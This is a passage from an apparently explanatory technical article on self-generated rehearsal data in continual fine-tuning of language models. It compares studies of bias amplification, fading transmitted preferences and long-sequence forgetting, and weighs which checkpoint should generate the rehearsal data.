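Using a fixed early checkpoint to write every rehearsal set keeps the checkpoint's errors from compounding, but can't correct them as real data could. If the original model writes every set at a temperature of 0.7, "he" appears in 77 per cent of the stories each time, instead of rising to 85 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the share stays near 70 per cent.

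### Five rounds of generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues trained their small model for five rounds on biographies generated by the newest model in each round. Some runs continued training from the newest weights, as a developer using rehearsal would, while others restarted each round from a fixed earlier checkpoint. A control run kept training on the human-written biographies.

The table shows the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's professions. All versions started with a gap of 13.2 and an MMLU score of 42.1, after one round on human text. The control ran for only four further rounds, so the last column compares MMLU scores after those four rounds.

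| Training text and starting weights | Gap after round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | MMLU after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, newest weights | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6 |
| Generated from real openings, newest weights | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 33.8 |
| Generated from three examples, newest weights | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 26.9 |
| Generated from real openings, fixed weights | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.3 |
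| Generated from three examples, fixed weights | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 39.4 |

Longer training doesn't explain the wider gap, because the gap narrowed slightly when the model kept training on human text. But most of the loss of general knowledge probably comes from repeated training on short biographies, since MMLU scores fell almost as far with human biographies as with text generated from real openings.

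The evidence that bias keeps growing over repeated rounds is weaker than the evidence that it rises in the first. The gap widened in the first round in all four versions with generated text, but only two ended at least 2 points above their first-round level. In a third it hardly changed. In the fourth it fell back to 13.5, but that model's accuracy at naming professions had also dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, so the smaller gap may not be an improvement. Proskurina and colleagues give no error bars.

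The gender gap changed far more in some professions than on average. In the version with real openings and the newest weights, the model recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses after training on human text, and 43 points more often after five rounds. The gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 21 points to 49. For software engineers, a 5-point gap in favour of women became a 6-point gap in favour of men.

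Other measures of bias gave different results. In the same version, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose in the first round but was back to its pre-tuning level by the fifth. The score on a different test of gender stereotypes doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse appear. They point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's training text. A model easily predicts text that its predecessor wrote, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the model hadn't begun to collapse.

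One round at the sampling temperature used, 0.9, has little effect, but under the worst-case assumptions five rounds would raise the engineer example from 70 to 81 per cent. Sharpened sampling could therefore have contributed more to the later rounds than to the first.

### A preference that fades over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found the opposite pattern when they passed a preference from one model to the next. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. After removing any reply that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then wrote the lists used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. They did this with three separately trained starting models.

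When asked to choose an animal, the starting models mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation mentioned them in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21 per cent. The untouched original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. Most of the decline came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal state had shifted from the original in the direction that the owl training had produced. About 58 per cent of that shift remained after ten generations. When they removed the default system prompt, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned an owl, but the shift was still present on all 20 test questions. A developer who tested such a model with a different system prompt from the one used in training could wrongly conclude that the preference had gone.

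The rate of decay may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of those models' number lists passed the filter. The share of lists that pass affects how much data the next generation gets, and it ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent among eight models trained the same way with different random seeds.

Each generation started without the preference and had to learn it again from numbers, whereas a model that rehearses its own text already has its old traits in its weights. Those traits would probably fade more slowly, unless the new task worked against them.

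Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, also found that repeated supervised tuning on generated text rarely amplified traits, which mostly persisted or weakened. The few increases depended on a narrow range of training settings. Repeated DPO, by contrast, could strengthen a trait while the model still wrote coherently, but the effect disappeared when each cycle started again from the base model.

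These results make runaway amplification look less likely than the worst-case calculation implies, at least for supervised tuning. They don't rule it out for social bias, because Roe and colleagues tested each trait with only 12 questions and trained on fairly small datasets. Repeated preference tuning calls for more caution, because they saw traits grow under DPO when training continued from the latest model, which is the usual practice.

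### A hundred tasks and 300 samples

Old skills can also fade because each new rehearsal set has to cover more of them. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not either of the Zhang teams behind *GeRe* and token selection) tested this over a much longer sequence than SSR's ten tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 small question-and-answer sets, one after another, and tested it on the same questions.

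The sequence had three versions. One paired random strings of characters, such as a six-character key with a four-character value. Another used invented facts about fictional people and places, and the third used real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. Each task had 100 items, or 50 in the version with real questions.

Every training example began with the same special token. Before each new task, the newest model generated 300 texts from that token alone, with no indication of which old task to imitate. The model then learned the new task while a KL loss on those texts kept its predictions close to the previous model's. The method discarded the texts after each task, so they did not accumulate.

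Zhang and colleagues combined this replay with three other techniques:

- **Merged LoRA:** After each task, the program adds the LoRA update to the main weights and starts a new one. The alternative is to keep changing one shared LoRA update, which gives all 100 tasks the same limited space.
- **Self-distillation:** A KL loss on the new task's examples limits how much the model's predictions change there.
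- **Weight protection:** A penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

The table gives accuracy after the last task, averaged over three runs. The last row is the combination that did well most consistently.

| Method | Random strings | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with shared LoRA | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
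| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| All four techniques | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

Replay was the strongest of the four techniques on its own, but the model still lost most of what it had learned. Replay worked much better when combined with merged LoRA. On the real questions, replay alone added 11.2 points over ordinary training and merged LoRA alone added 2.7, but together they added 46.9. Replay provides examples of what to preserve, and merged LoRA seems to give the model more room to preserve it.

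Across all combinations of the other techniques, adding replay raised final accuracy by an average of 9.5 points on random strings, 18.5 on invented facts and 19.3 on real questions. Self-distillation was less useful when replay was already present. Adding self-distillation to replay and merged LoRA lowered accuracy on the real questions from 48.2 to 39.0 per cent.

Models remembered recent tasks much better than older ones. With replay alone, accuracy on a task halved after 4 more tasks for random strings, 6 for invented facts and 11 for real questions. The best combinations delayed this to 19, 32 and 44 tasks, but accuracy kept falling. With replay and merged LoRA, the final model correctly answered 98 per cent of the real questions from the last ten tasks and 21 per cent of those from the first 50, as calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report. For random strings, the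 corresponding figures were 89 and 0.1 per cent.

The size of the rehearsal set helps to explain this. Before the last task, the model had seen 9,900 random pairs, so 300 samples could include at most 3 per cent of them. The newest model also generated those samples itself, so they couldn't include pairs it had already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues didn't replay 300 real examples for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the small sample and how much from forgetting in the model that generated it.

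Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 0.7 in one combination left average accuracy about the same (21.2 against 20.8 per cent) but made accuracy vary almost four times as much across the three runs. The stable average is consistent with the use of a KL loss, but a temperature change that barely affects the average can still make a single run unreliable.

Before the first task, the model averaged 69.4 per cent on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After 100 tasks of invented facts or real questions, versions with replay, weight protection and merged LoRA averaged about 13 per cent. The special token had appeared only before the new questions and answers, so the texts the model generated from it probably contained little else. Rehearsal therefore did little to preserve skills from pretraining, and the newest model retained fewer of them after each task.

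### Which checkpoint should write the data

A developer can sample rehearsal text each time from the first checkpoint or from the latest one, or can generate a set after each stage and store it, as SSR does.

| Source of the rehearsal data | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | The original model's skills, with its biases and errors near their original level | Skills learned in later updates |
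| Latest checkpoint | Old and new skills that the model still has | Skills that have already faded; errors can also compound |
| A stored set from each stage | Each skill as it was just after training | Anything missing from the stored sets |

None of the experiments above compares these designs under the same conditions. SSR lost only 1.6 points on old tasks over a ten-task sequence. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained lost far more, but they were trained on ten times as many tasks and tested on exact recall.

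Rehearsing from the first checkpoint suits a developer who mainly wants to keep the abilities of a downloaded chat model, and it requires only one saved copy. But the first checkpoint's answers can work against later updates. If the sixth update lowers the figure in the engineer example to 50 per cent, rehearsal from the first checkpoint will pull it back towards 70. Rehearsal from the latest checkpoint would keep it at 50, even with low-temperature sampling, because lowering the temperature doesn't favour either answer when both are equally likely.

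Stored rehearsal sets protect skills learned in later updates without repeated copying, because later models don't rewrite the answers. An error in a stored answer remains, but it doesn't get worse from round to round. If an update deliberately changes a behaviour, the developer can delete the affected examples or have the new model answer them again.

Training time is a larger obstacle than storage, which is rarely a problem. Three hundred texts of at most 384 tokens, the limit that Zhang and colleagues used, take up about half a megabyte, while a copy of a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But at 300 texts per task, there would be 29,700 stored texts after 99 tasks, all to be rehearsed alongside 50 or 100 new examples. Rehearsing a different random selection at each update would reduce training time, and a text left out of one update would still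 be available for the next.

For a chat model that keeps learning new tasks, the best choice is probably to combine general dialogues from the first checkpoint with a stored set for each later task. The developer would have to watch for conflicts between the two, because the first checkpoint may answer questions about a later task badly. Leaving out subjects that an update was meant to change would help, as in preference tuning.
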